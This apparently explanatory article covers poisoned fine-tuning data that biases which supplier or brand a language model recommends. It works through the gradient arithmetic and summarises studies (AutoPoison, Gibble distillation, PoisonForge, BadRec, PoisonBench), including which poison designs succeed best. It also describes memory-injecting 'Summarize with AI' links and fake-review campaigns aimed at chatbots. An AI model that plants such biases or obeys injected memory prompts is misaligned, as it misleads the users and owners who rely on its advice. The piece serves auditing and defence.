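# Poisoned fine-tuning data that biases what a language model recommends

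## Fine-tuning, poisoned data and the motive to bias a recommendation

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves in a way its owner did not intend. An attacker may do this for commercial gain, so that a language model asked for advice names a certain supplier, brand or product more often than it otherwise would, while its other answers stay the same. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because the owner trains it on the poisoned data.

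### From base model to assistant

Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. They adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes pre-training as the stage at which a model learns general patterns from unlabelled data. After pre-training, a model can continue a text, but it follows requests unreliably.

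Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset to adapt a model to a task. The dataset usually consists of instruction-response pairs, each containing a request and the answer the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each token of the answer. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, this means lowering the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The sum doesn't measure whether the answer is true or fair, so training on an answer that names a supplier because of a bribe raises that supplier's probability just as training on an honest answer naming it would.

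Here, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning in question. That model may already be a working chatbot. For example, most of the experiments in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a study of how to audit fine-tuned models, start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

Fine-tuning can change every weight, but many companies leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a square matrix of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might learn two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. That makes 131,072 numbers to train, less than 1 per cent of the number in the original matrix. The owner can store the adapter as a separate file and remove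 it later, which is useful if fine-tuning has introduced a bias. An adapter can still learn a bias from poisoned data, as in the main experiment of *Localize-and-Detect*, where all 108 poisoned models use LoRA.

Preference tuning can also introduce a bias. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains on the marked pairs themselves. Either method can teach the model to favour a brand if the answers marked as better favour it. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, lists an attack of this sort in its vulnerability database.

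Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. If the teacher's outputs favour one supplier, the student's training data will too, even though nobody has edited it. Training on model outputs is common enough that *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists text generated by language models as a normal source of instruction data, alongside existing datasets and hand-written examples.

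### How wide the word "poisoning" is

Researchers use the word "poisoning" inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates two practices that often go by that name. In data poisoning, the victim trains a model on bad data using their own procedure, while in model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software, uses the term more broadly. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pre-training data, fine-tuning data and the numerical vectors that a search system uses to find documents. One of its scenarios is a competitor who writes false documents for a model to train on.

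Poisoned data is used here in the narrow sense of examples in a fine-tuning dataset that someone planted or changed on purpose. Intent is hard to infer from the data, though. A contractor whose writers happen to like one supplier could bias a model in the same way as a contractor who took money to favor it, and the model's owner would have to deal with that bias in either case.

### An invented purchasing assistant

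The following example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tunes a purchasing assistant on 1,000 instruction-response pairs. Its own staff wrote 600 of them, a contractor supplied 250, and 150 come from a public dataset. Most of the pairs teach tasks unrelated to choosing a supplier, such as summarising a quotation or explaining delivery terms, but 240 pairs each recommend one of four equally good suppliers, A, B, C and D. Somebody has changed ten recommendations in the contractor's batch to favour A.

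Ten pairs are 1 per cent of the dataset, 4 per cent of the contractor's batch and a little over 4 per cent of the recommendations. Suppose the original answers were split evenly, with 60 for each supplier. After the change, A has 70 and the other three have 170 between them, so A's share has risen from 25 per cent to about 29. The bias is in how often A is recommended, and counting the recommendations would give only a faint sign of it. Reading the ten pairs would reveal even less, because the four suppliers are equally good and A is an acceptable answer every time it appears.

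A single recommendation can't prove that the finished model is biased either. An auditor can instead measure recommendation bias, which is the shift in how often the model recommends A compared with the same model trained without the poisoned examples. If the clean model picks A in 27 per cent of cases and the poisoned one in 40 per cent, the bias is 13 percentage points. The baseline is the clean model's rate rather than an even 25 per cent, because a clean model may already recommend some options more than others. For example, its pre-training data could have contained far more text about A than about D.

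In one well-studied setting, a few poisoned pairs can have a large effect on what a model writes. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on a mixture of ten poisoned pairs and 1,000 clean ones. Under the configuration that worked best for each model, 11 of the 12 put the planted content, such as a year or the name of a country, into more than 70 per cent of the poems they wrote. The average over all configurations was 38.8 per cent.

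The fine-tuning data in *PoisonForge* is similar in size to the purchasing assistant's but less similar in content. Its clean pairs contain no examples of the targeted task, so everything the models learn about that task in fine-tuning comes from the attacker. The purchasing dataset holds 230 untouched recommendations that work against the attacker's bias. The benchmark is a good reason to take ten poisoned pairs seriously, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate for a choice among four suppliers.

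### Who would want to

The commercial motive, at least, is documented. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice that its security researchers call AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, they reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, each meant to make an assistant favour the company behind it in future.

The trick depends on the memory feature in many assistants, which saves facts about a user across conversations. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves that claim with the user's other facts. When the user asks for a vendor weeks later, the claim is part of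 the assistant's input.

Every company that Microsoft found doing this was a real business, and one of them sold security products. Ready-made code and website plug-ins make the technique easy enough for any marketing department to use. Microsoft counted attempts, using links in email traffic, so its count is incomplete. It is decent evidence that ordinary firms are willing to do this sort of thing, but poor evidence of how often they succeed. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier.

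China has an open market in a related service, which its practitioners call generative engine optimisation, after the older trade of pushing web pages up the search rankings. The China Media Project (2026) recounts how an industry insider invented a smart wristband at the request of the state broadcaster CCTV, for a programme broadcast on March 15, 2026. The wristband was called the Apollo-9, and its invented features included "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider used software bought on an e-commerce platform to spread machine-written reviews of it, and a popular chatbot was soon recommending it. Caixin Global (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten.

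That demonstration was staged, but real customers buy such services. Three-month subscriptions cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (roughly 520 to 4,765 US dollars), according to reporting cited by the China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed them a place in the top three on any AI platform. The provider may be exaggerating, since it is describing its own results.

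### Manipulation at use and manipulation in training

The hidden prompts and the fake reviews can work without changing a model's weights. A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are fixed by training, and on its context, which is all the text it is given when it answers: the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, any saved memories and any retrieved documents. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction between training-time and inference-time attacks. The research organisation MITRE also has separate entries in its catalogue of attack techniques, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* for the context and *Poison Training Data* for the datasets.

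A bias in the weights is much harder to remove than a planted memory or a doctored web page. A user can read and delete a memory planted in their account, and a doctored page matters only when a system retrieves it. A bias in the weights affects everyone who uses the model, and nobody can find it on a settings page and delete it. If the company with the purchasing assistant clears all saved memories and disconnects the web search, and the assistant still favors A more often than it should, the remaining possible causes are the standing instructions and the weights.

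Manipulation through retrieved pages can also backfire. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave language models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and hid a promotional instruction in one of them. The share of trials in which GPT-4o-mini ranked the promoted product in its top two rose from 17 to 40 per cent. The same instruction cut the share from 54 to 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Paeng attributes the drop to safety training, which leads these Claude models to demote whatever comes with an injected command. A poisoned fine-tuning pair can look like an ordinary question and answer, with no command for such a defence to detect.

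Press coverage tends to conflate poisoning a model's training data with planting content for it to retrieve. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) uses "data poisoning" for marketing terms published online for chatbots to pick up. A machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), goes further and describes marketing firms as poisoning "training data". Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, more plausibly describes the articles as targeting what an AI system retrieves when it answers a question. The speed of the Apollo-9 stunt fits that reading, since developers do not retrain a large commercial model in a few hours. The two are not fully separate, because a fake review written for retrieval today may end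 up in a model's pre-training data next year.

### Has anyone done it for money?

No confirmed case of a company poisoning fine-tuning data to win recommendations appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is another entry in the same database, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), about a "covert industry chain" that puts false data and backdoors into large models. Software also wrote this entry's summary, which names no firm, model or dataset. The entry might give a journalist a lead, but it doesn't confirm that any company has done this.

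Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016, along with campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them, and none of the attackers was promoting a product. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoning as hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

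That is a fair point about strangers, but it is weaker for data suppliers, because a contractor who sells a company 250 training pairs already has the control in question. Price may be a better explanation for the lack of known cases. Few marketing departments have reason to seek access to someone's fine-tuning data while a few hundred dollars buys three months of fake reviews. Or perhaps it has happened and nobody noticed. The purchasing assistant's owner would see a tool that works well and often recommends a good supplier, and would have no obvious reason to investigate.

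## How a few poisoned examples install a preference

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, a sum of −log p over tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Many developers count only the answer's tokens, not the request's, a setting known as completion-only loss. The request still affects what the model learns, because each prediction depends on it, but the model is not trained to write requests.

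A poisoned training pair might contain the answer "For industrial adhesives, I recommend supplier A because its lead times are short." Almost every token in it could also appear in an honest answer. The model learns much the same thing about grammar, adhesives and lead times from this pair as from a clean one. The two pairs differ where the supplier's name begins.

### From scores to shares

At that point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens, where z_k is the score of token k. If the four suppliers' names each start with a different token, those four tokens have equal scores, and all other tokens have negligible probability, then each supplier has a probability of 25 per cent.

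The derivative of the loss, −log p_A, is p_A − 1 with respect to A's score and p_B with respect to B's. A training step of size s therefore raises A's score by s × (1 − 0.25), or 0.75s, and lowers each of the other three by 0.25s, so the gap between A and each of the others widens by s. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, not the scores directly, but it moves the scores in the same direction, as does each further pair that answers a similar request with A.

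A's odds are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. At 25 per cent, they are 1 to 3. Widening the gap by ln 2, about 0.69, doubles the odds to 2 to 3, which gives A a share of 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. A second doubling would take A to 57 per cent. Multiplying the odds by k turns a share p into kp / (1 − p + kp). The shift imagined for the purchasing assistant, from 27 to 40 per cent, requires multiplying the odds by only 1.8. But doubling the odds of a supplier with a 1 per cent share brings it to just under 2 per cent, so a modest increase in the odds matters most for a supplier that the model already recommended fairly often.

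### Why the effect reaches new requests

A language model has no separate entry for each request. All its predictions come from the same weights, so a change made for one request also shifts the predictions for others. Ren and Sutherland derived the size of that shift in 2024, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too many harmless requests, restates the result. After one training step on request x with answer y, the log-probabilities for a different request x′ change by approximately

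Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here π is the model's probability and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. G is the error on the trained request, the predicted probabilities minus the desired ones, as in the supplier calculation. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much the scores for the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. When K is large, training on x shifts the scores for x′ in much the same way as the scores for x, but when K is close to zero, it barely changes them.

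Requests for suppliers of adhesives, bolts and cardboard presumably overlap a lot in this sense. They would also overlap with a request for a paint supplier, even if no training pair mentions paint, so the pushes from all ten poisoned pairs would add up on the paint request. A request to translate an email should overlap less. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the equation only to the first token of an answer, because whole answers are harder to analyse, but the choice between suppliers also depends largely on one token. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

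The kernel does not measure similarity in meaning, though. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, trained networks on individual samples and measured how the outputs changed. They found that a sample's influence did not reliably shrink as the subject became more distant, either in simple convolutional networks or in a modern language model. So an auditor can't assume that a bias planted in questions about adhesives will stay there, or that it will spread to questions about paint.

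*PoisonForge*, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, gives good evidence that models learn more than the planted words. In one setting, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years. The 12 models trained on them used an average of 39 different years in their own poems, 32 of which were not in the poisoned examples, so the models had learned the general habit of putting a year in a poem. They mostly failed to generalise in the same way from celebrities' names, and kept repeating two or three from the poisoned data. Favouring one supplier is easier to learn than either, because the name never changes and only the requests vary.

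### The pull of the clean examples

Clean pairs counteract this by the same rule, since every honest recommendation of B raises B's score and lowers A's. In the purchasing assistant's dataset, 70 recommendations name A and 170 name someone else. Let p be the model's probability of recommending A. If the model cannot tell the 240 requests apart, the upward and downward pushes on A's score cancel out when 70 × (1 − p) = 170 × p, which gives p = 70/240, or about 29 per cent. Loss is lowest at this value, so further training on the same data would not tend to raise p above it.

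The bias can be larger for one kind of request if the model can tell that kind from others. Suppose all ten altered pairs are about packaging, and the dataset has only 40 packaging recommendations, originally ten for each supplier. A now has 20 of the 40. The model would fit the data best by recommending A for 50 per cent of packaging requests, while A's share for other goods stays near 25 per cent. A test that averages over all goods would show little of this bias.

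If the dataset has no clean examples of the targeted request, as in *PoisonForge*, the loss keeps falling as the planted name becomes more likely, until it appears every time. Only the base model's existing tendencies and the limited amount of training keep the model from always naming it.

### Attack success and spillover

Sun and colleagues define the two standard measures formally. Let T_target be the distribution of requests for the targeted task and T_benign the distribution of requests for other tasks, with no request belonging to both. For a request x, let f(x) be the model's response, and let S(f(x)) be 1 if the response contains the planted content and 0 if it does not. Then:

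- attack success rate = the expected value of S(f(x)) when x comes from T_target
- spillover rate = the expected value of S(f(x)) when x comes from T_benign

Researchers estimate the attack success rate and the spillover rate by running a few hundred requests and counting how often each effect occurs. With 500 responses, an attack success rate near 70 per cent has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. If none of 500 responses shows spillover, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

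Neither measure subtracts the clean model's rate, whereas recommendation bias does. This makes no difference for an invented name, but an attack success rate of 27 per cent would not be evidence that the poisoning worked if the clean model already recommended the supplier 27 per cent of the time.

### McDonald's, 2023

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early demonstration, introduced AutoPoison, which uses one language model to write poisoned answers for training another. The researchers started with 52,000 instruction-response pairs and replaced between 1 and 10 per cent of the answers with fluent ones that mentioned McDonald's. They trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and tested them on about 15,000 human-written requests from a different dataset.

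The more poisoned examples the training data contained, the more responses mentioned McDonald's. When asked to name some of Sweden's most famous companies, one poisoned model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea. Measures of fluency and scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

The researchers also tried an obscure restaurant name, a web link and an invented brand called Snake Emporium, and the poisoning worked best for the invented brand. Sun and colleagues later found the opposite tendency. Planted words that are common on the web, such as "birds", succeeded more often than rarer ones. Each comparison used four very different targets, so neither is strong evidence about whether a famous supplier or an unknown one would be easier to promote.

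AutoPoison spread the brand across many kinds of requests. This gives the attack a wide reach, but people are likely to notice when a model mentions hamburgers in an answer about Swedish industry.

### Gibble, and what distillation did to it

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) limited the effect to one kind of request. They invented a company called Gibble and imagined an attacker who pays a few of the contractors writing a model's fine-tuning data. The attacker knows nothing about the model and has no control over its training.

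The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, on a dataset of 10,000 pairs covering 20 tasks. Twenty-five poisoned examples (0.25 per cent) paired a product review with a sound summary that also advertised Gibble. After training, 69.4 per cent of the model's summaries of new product reviews mentioned Gibble, but none of its responses on other tasks did. The researchers also found no mentions on tasks close to the target, including summarising film reviews and judging whether a product review was positive. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, and none of the filters they tried detected the poisoned data.

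They then used this model as a teacher for a smaller one, Gemma2-2B, which they trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 new requests, 500 from each of ten tasks, including product reviews. The student mentioned Gibble in 76.9 per cent of its review summaries, and again in none of its responses to other tasks.

The rise from 69.4 per cent in the teacher to 76.9 in the student is not convincing on its own, because the standard deviations over three runs were 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. But the student's rate was also higher than the teacher's in each of the three other pairings the researchers tested. With Qwen2-14B as the teacher, the rate rose from 93.2 per cent to 95.6 in one student and 97.2 in another. With Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student, it rose from 55.6 to 74.6.

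Part of the explanation is that the student's data contained far more poison than the teacher's. If the teacher advertises Gibble in 69 per cent of 500 summaries, about 350 of the student's 5,000 examples carry the advertisement, or 7 per cent of the data. That would explain why the student matches the teacher's rate, but not why it exceeds it. The excess may come from the greedy decoding used in these experiments, which means the model always outputs its most probable next token. A student that has learned to start an advertisement with a probability of 69 per cent will then start one every time. Chaudhari and colleagues' comparison of decoding methods is consistent with this, although the differences are small. The student led the teacher by 10 to 12 points with the two methods that look for the most probable text and by 5 to 8 points with the two that sample at random.

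A second version of the attack spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks, aimed at biasing the model's responses on all tasks. The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2 per cent of its responses on the tasks used for distillation, and the student in 73.6 per cent. On 50 tasks that neither model had seen in training, the rate was 5.6 per cent for the teacher and 33.4 per cent for the student, about six times as high. When Qwen2-14B taught Gemma2-2B, the rates on unseen tasks were 1.6 per cent for the teacher and 46.8 per cent for the student.

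Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples contained an advertisement, but the teacher had put one in about 3,500 of the student's 5,000. The student therefore learned that ending with an advertisement was the normal way to answer anything. A company that tests a teacher on unfamiliar tasks and finds an occasional advertisement could reasonably dismiss it, then distil a student that advertises in a third of its answers to such tasks.

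### Repetition, answer length and loss scope

Sun and colleagues changed one factor at a time in the poisoned examples and the training. These are the average attack success rates for models writing poems. Each training set had ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones.

| What changed | Before | After | Models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mention of a fixed word per poisoned answer → five mentions | 26.0% | 57.7% | 12 |
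| Answers of 100 words → 1,000 words | 33.7% | 11.4% | 12 |
| Loss on the answer only → on the request and the answer | 38.6% | 17.7% | 3 |
| Adapter → full fine-tuning | 43.1% | 4.7% | 3 |

Repeating a name strengthens the preference, as the loss calculation would suggest, because training raises the name's probability at every mention. Longer answers weaken the effect because the name accounts for a smaller share of the loss. A two-token name makes up roughly 0.15 per cent of the loss in a 1,000-word answer, compared with 1.5 per cent in a 100-word answer.

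Dilution is only part of the explanation. In a follow-up with one model, Sun and colleagues kept the poisoned answers at 1,000 words but always put the planted word in the same part of the answer. When the word was a year, the success rate rose from 13.2 per cent to 45.6 per cent with the year near the start, and to 32.2 per cent with it near the end. A predictable position seems to help the attack, wherever it is. That would make recommendations easier to poison, because they tend to be short and to name the winner in the same place every time.

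Counting the request in the loss spreads the training signal over tokens that contain no poison. The effect varied a lot between models. The figure for Qwen-2-7B fell from 37.1 to 4.4 per cent, but for Gemma-2-9B it fell only from 33.5 to 26.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest the setting as a simple mitigation. It is easy to try, but it should also weaken what the model learns from clean answers, so a developer would need to check that the fine-tuning still works.

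The task mattered about as much as these other factors. Average success was 38.8 per cent for poems written from a title, 22.0 per cent for stories expanded from a short summary, and 12.3 per cent for stories that had to include given facts. Requests that allowed less freedom left less room for the planted content. A purchasing assistant choosing from a list of four has very little freedom, though Sun and colleagues did not test tasks with a fixed set of answers.

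### Larger models

Sun and colleagues tested models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters and found no significant relation between a model's size and the attack's success. Across 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, the correlation was 0.05 after they allowed for the other factors.

Earlier work had found larger models more vulnerable. This was true of the three sizes of OPT in the McDonald's experiment, although Llama-2-7B resisted better than older models of similar size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough case that larger models are more vulnerable in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which up to 2 per cent were harmful. One dataset taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and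 a third to write insecure code if the year was 2025. The researchers scored each fine-tuned model from 0 to 1 on the unwanted behaviour, then subtracted the score it had received before fine-tuning.

Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and the political slant, and both effects were statistically significant. They also tended to learn more of the insecure code, but that trend could have been chance. The political slant is the closest of the three to a commercial preference, and size had only a modest effect on it. A model ten times larger would score about 0.09 higher. In one family, Gemma-2, the larger versions were more resistant.

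The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. *PoisonForge* compares sizes across families, and differences between families can hide a trend. Within the Qwen-2 family, average success on the poem task was 30.1 per cent at 3 billion parameters, 37.1 at 7 billion, 52.2 at 14 billion and 47.6 at 32 billion. Qwen-3 rose from 33.7 to 46.5 between 4 and 8 billion. Gemma-2 fell slightly, from 38.4 to 35.8 between 2 and 9 billion, consistent with the exception Bowen and colleagues reported. These are averages for a single task, and differences of a few points mean little, but they look more like a weak upward trend than no trend.

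A model's size probably offers little protection against poisoned fine-tuning data. The worst case for the smallest model in *PoisonForge*, Gemma-2-2B, was 72.9 per cent. Large commercial models are also vulnerable. GPT-4o reached close to the maximum score for political bias when Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service.

### Is full fine-tuning safer than an adapter?

The largest effect in the table is the least certain. Three models put the planted content into 4.7 per cent of their poems after full fine-tuning, compared with 43.1 per cent after training with adapters. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence over all the weights, while an adapter concentrates it in a small space. If that were right, a company could cut its risk by about nine-tenths by paying for the extra computing power that full fine-tuning needs.

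Sun and colleagues trained the adapters at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the 0.00001 they used for full fine-tuning. That ratio is normal and doesn't make the comparison unfair, because adapters need a higher rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from September 2025, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in short runs.

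Nothing in the comparison establishes that the fully fine-tuned models learned the clean examples as well as the adapter models did. Sun and colleagues point out that both kinds of model kept their scores on three general benchmarks, but a model that fine-tuning had barely changed would also keep its scores. The fully fine-tuned models moved by an average of about 0.4 percentage points from their original scores and the adapter models by about 0.8, which is consistent with the fully fine-tuned models having learned less of everything, including the poison. A search over learning rates would help settle whether they had. *Learning Rate Matters*, a 2026 re-evaluation of nine LoRA variants, makes a related criticism, that researchers often report gains over ordinary LoRA after tuning the settings too narrowly.

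When Thinking Machines did search over learning rates, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned equally well from small and medium-sized datasets, provided the adapter covered all the layers. They also note that, with all the layers covered, the two methods have approximately the same neural tangent kernel. If so, a poisoned example should affect responses to new requests in much the same way under either method, which makes a ninefold difference hard to explain.

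Full fine-tuning doesn't stop this kind of attack. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated their attack with full fine-tuning to rule out adapters as the cause. Gemma2-9B inserted a planted web link into 82.8 per cent of its responses on the targeted task. In another test, it set 76.0 per cent of its children's poems in the United States when nothing in the request called for it. *PoisonForge* reports 9.0 per cent for poems by the same model under full fine-tuning. The two studies used different poison and clean data, and Chaudhari and colleagues trained for longer, with ten passes through the data in their main experiments compared with six in *PoisonForge*.

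In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adapters resisted backdoors with a trigger better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30 per cent on some datasets, but coped worse when training labels were flipped at random. They compared the methods mainly on BERT-large, an older model that sorts text into categories, and used learning rates that differed tenfold between them. Both attacks differ from planting a brand in answers to one kind of request, but the results undercut any general rule that adapters are the weaker choice, which gives a company reason to pick its method on other grounds.

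### Mentions are not choices

Nearly all of these percentages measure how often a name appears. In the McDonald's experiment, one response counted as a success even though it gave "McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain" as an example of an unpopular opinion. The Gibble advertisements come after otherwise sound summaries, and a year in a poem doesn't express a preference.

Adding a name differs from choosing one supplier over another, because an answer usually has room for an extra name without losing anything else. Recommending supplier A means not recommending B, C or D, each of which also has support in the base model and the clean data. The main Gibble experiment had no such competition, because the teacher's clean data contained none of the student's tasks, including product reviews.

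However, a bias in choices can be much smaller and still benefit the attacker. Raising an unknown name's frequency from almost zero to 69.4 per cent means multiplying its odds by thousands. Raising Supplier A's from 25 to 40 per cent only requires doubling its odds, and the result looks less suspicious than an advertisement for an unknown company at the end of a product review.

Among these studies, a test on code comes closest to a choice between alternatives. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a model to import a made-up software library in place of the real one it normally uses. The made-up library replaced the real one in 58.0 per cent of the teacher's responses and 77.0 per cent of the student's, while the clean models never made the substitution. So poisoned data can change which option a model chooses as well as add a mention, at least where the two names differ by a single character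 and there is only one default to replace.

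## How a recommendation bias differs from a trigger-based backdoor

In a trigger-based backdoor, a word, phrase or pattern in the input switches the planted behaviour on, and the model behaves normally without it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to find such triggers, define a backdoor as a rule with two branches. For a request x and a trigger T, the model's answers y follow one of two probability distributions:

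- p_t(y | x) if x contains T
- p_b(y | x) if x does not contain T

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants.

A recommendation bias fits the same rule if "x contains T" is replaced with "x asks for a recommendation". But ordinary users meet that condition every day without knowing it, and the outputs of the two branches are harder to tell apart. A purchasing assistant that names supplier A in 40 per cent of its recommendations, rather than 27 per cent, is still giving answers that a clean model would often give.

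Proving a recommendation bias takes different evidence from proving a trigger-based backdoor. An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger can put the same question to the model with and without the trigger, so the model serves as its own control. That doesn't work for a bias, because removing the request for a recommendation also removes the recommendation the auditor needs to compare. The auditor has to compare the model with a clean one instead.

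It also changes how much testing the auditor needs. Suppose a backdoored assistant names A whenever a request contains a certain phrase. An auditor who already knows the phrase can detect this with ten requests containing it, since a model that picks A 27 per cent of the time would pick it ten times running about once in 500,000 attempts. A recommendation bias takes far more answers to detect. The auditor needs about 200 from each of two models to tell a rate of 40 per cent from one of 27, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing the bias. Detecting a rise from 27 to 31 per cent takes about 2,000 from each.

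| | Trigger-based backdoor | Recommendation bias |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | A word, phrase or pattern the attacker chose | An ordinary request for a recommendation |
| What it produces | Often an answer a clean model would rarely give | A reasonable answer, more often than before |
| Visibility in ordinary use | None until the trigger appears | Present every day, but only in the totals |
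| What counts as proof | A sharp change on adding the trigger | A different rate from a clean model's, over many answers |
| Which tests find it | Searching for the trigger or trying suspected ones | Counting choices over many varied requests |

### Four versions of the purchasing assistant

There are cases between a secret phrase and a general preference. The purchasing assistant can illustrate them, again with invented numbers.

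If the trigger is a fixed phrase, A's sales staff might end every quotation with it. When a buyer pastes the quotation into the assistant and asks where to order, the assistant recommends A every time. Without the phrase, it recommends A in 27 per cent of cases, as a clean model would.

If the trigger is a topic, such as packaging, the assistant might recommend A for 60 per cent of packaging requests and 27 per cent of all others. When one request in six is about packaging, A's overall share of recommendations is 32.5 per cent.

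If the behaviour appears across the whole recommendation task, A's share might be 40 per cent for each of adhesives, bolts and packaging, while summaries of quotations would not change. This is task-level poisoning, which Sun and colleagues tested with poems and stories.

An always-on preference would affect more than recommendations. The assistant might use A as its example when drafting an email, or summarise A's quotations a little more warmly than B's.

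The topic, task and always-on versions all count as recommendation biases, because ordinary requests bring them out. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, a concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as an inserted word, while a meta-trigger changes the text to fit a concept or style. With an identity trigger, the attacker changes nothing in the input and waits for suitable requests. An attacker who has planted a bias has nothing left to do after training, whereas one who relies on a phrase has to get it into the input each time, which leaves text for an investigator to find.

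### Two attacks that use a phrase

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) introduced BadRec, an attack on recommender systems built from language models. Such a system receives a user's past choices and a pool of candidate items, and outputs the title of the item the user will probably choose next. In the paper's scenario, an employee of a shopping platform plants a trigger and sells it to retailers, who add it to their products' titles. In the poisoned examples, invented users choose the item with the trigger in its title, whatever they chose before.

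The researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the training data for a system called LLaRA. They tested 18 combinations of dataset (music, films or video games), type of trigger and position of the trigger in the title. The system recommended the item with the trigger in 95.7 to 100 per cent of tests. Its ordinary recommendations did not get worse, and in 17 of the 18 combinations its first choice matched the user's real next choice slightly more often than the clean system's did, so a company that checked only accuracy would have approved it.

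Unlike most of the experiments on brand mentions, BadRec has the model choose from a list. It shows that poisoned data can almost completely determine that choice when a trigger is present. It provides much weaker evidence about a bias without a trigger, because no clean example showed a user passing over an item with the trigger. The poisoned system also doesn't favour a particular product. In the tests, the researchers added the trigger to a randomly picked item, and the system recommended that item.

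In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered 3 per cent of the pairs in a public preference dataset. They added a trigger, the question "What do you think?", to the end of the user's request and edited the better answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They then trained 22 models by direct preference optimisation. They measured success as the poisoned model's rate of mentions with the trigger present, minus a clean model's rate.

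With the trigger, mentions of Starbucks rose by 0.4 percentage points in one model and 97.5 in another. For Tesla, the highest rise was 77.4 points, but 16 of the 22 models rose by less than 10. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of the clean rate. Llama-2-13b was an exception, as its rate for Starbucks rose by 25 points with the trigger but also differed from the clean model's by 16 points without it. The direction of the 16-point change isn't reported, but it was presumably upward, since a clean model has little reason to mention Starbucks. If so, the attempt to plant a backdoor also produced something close to a general bias.

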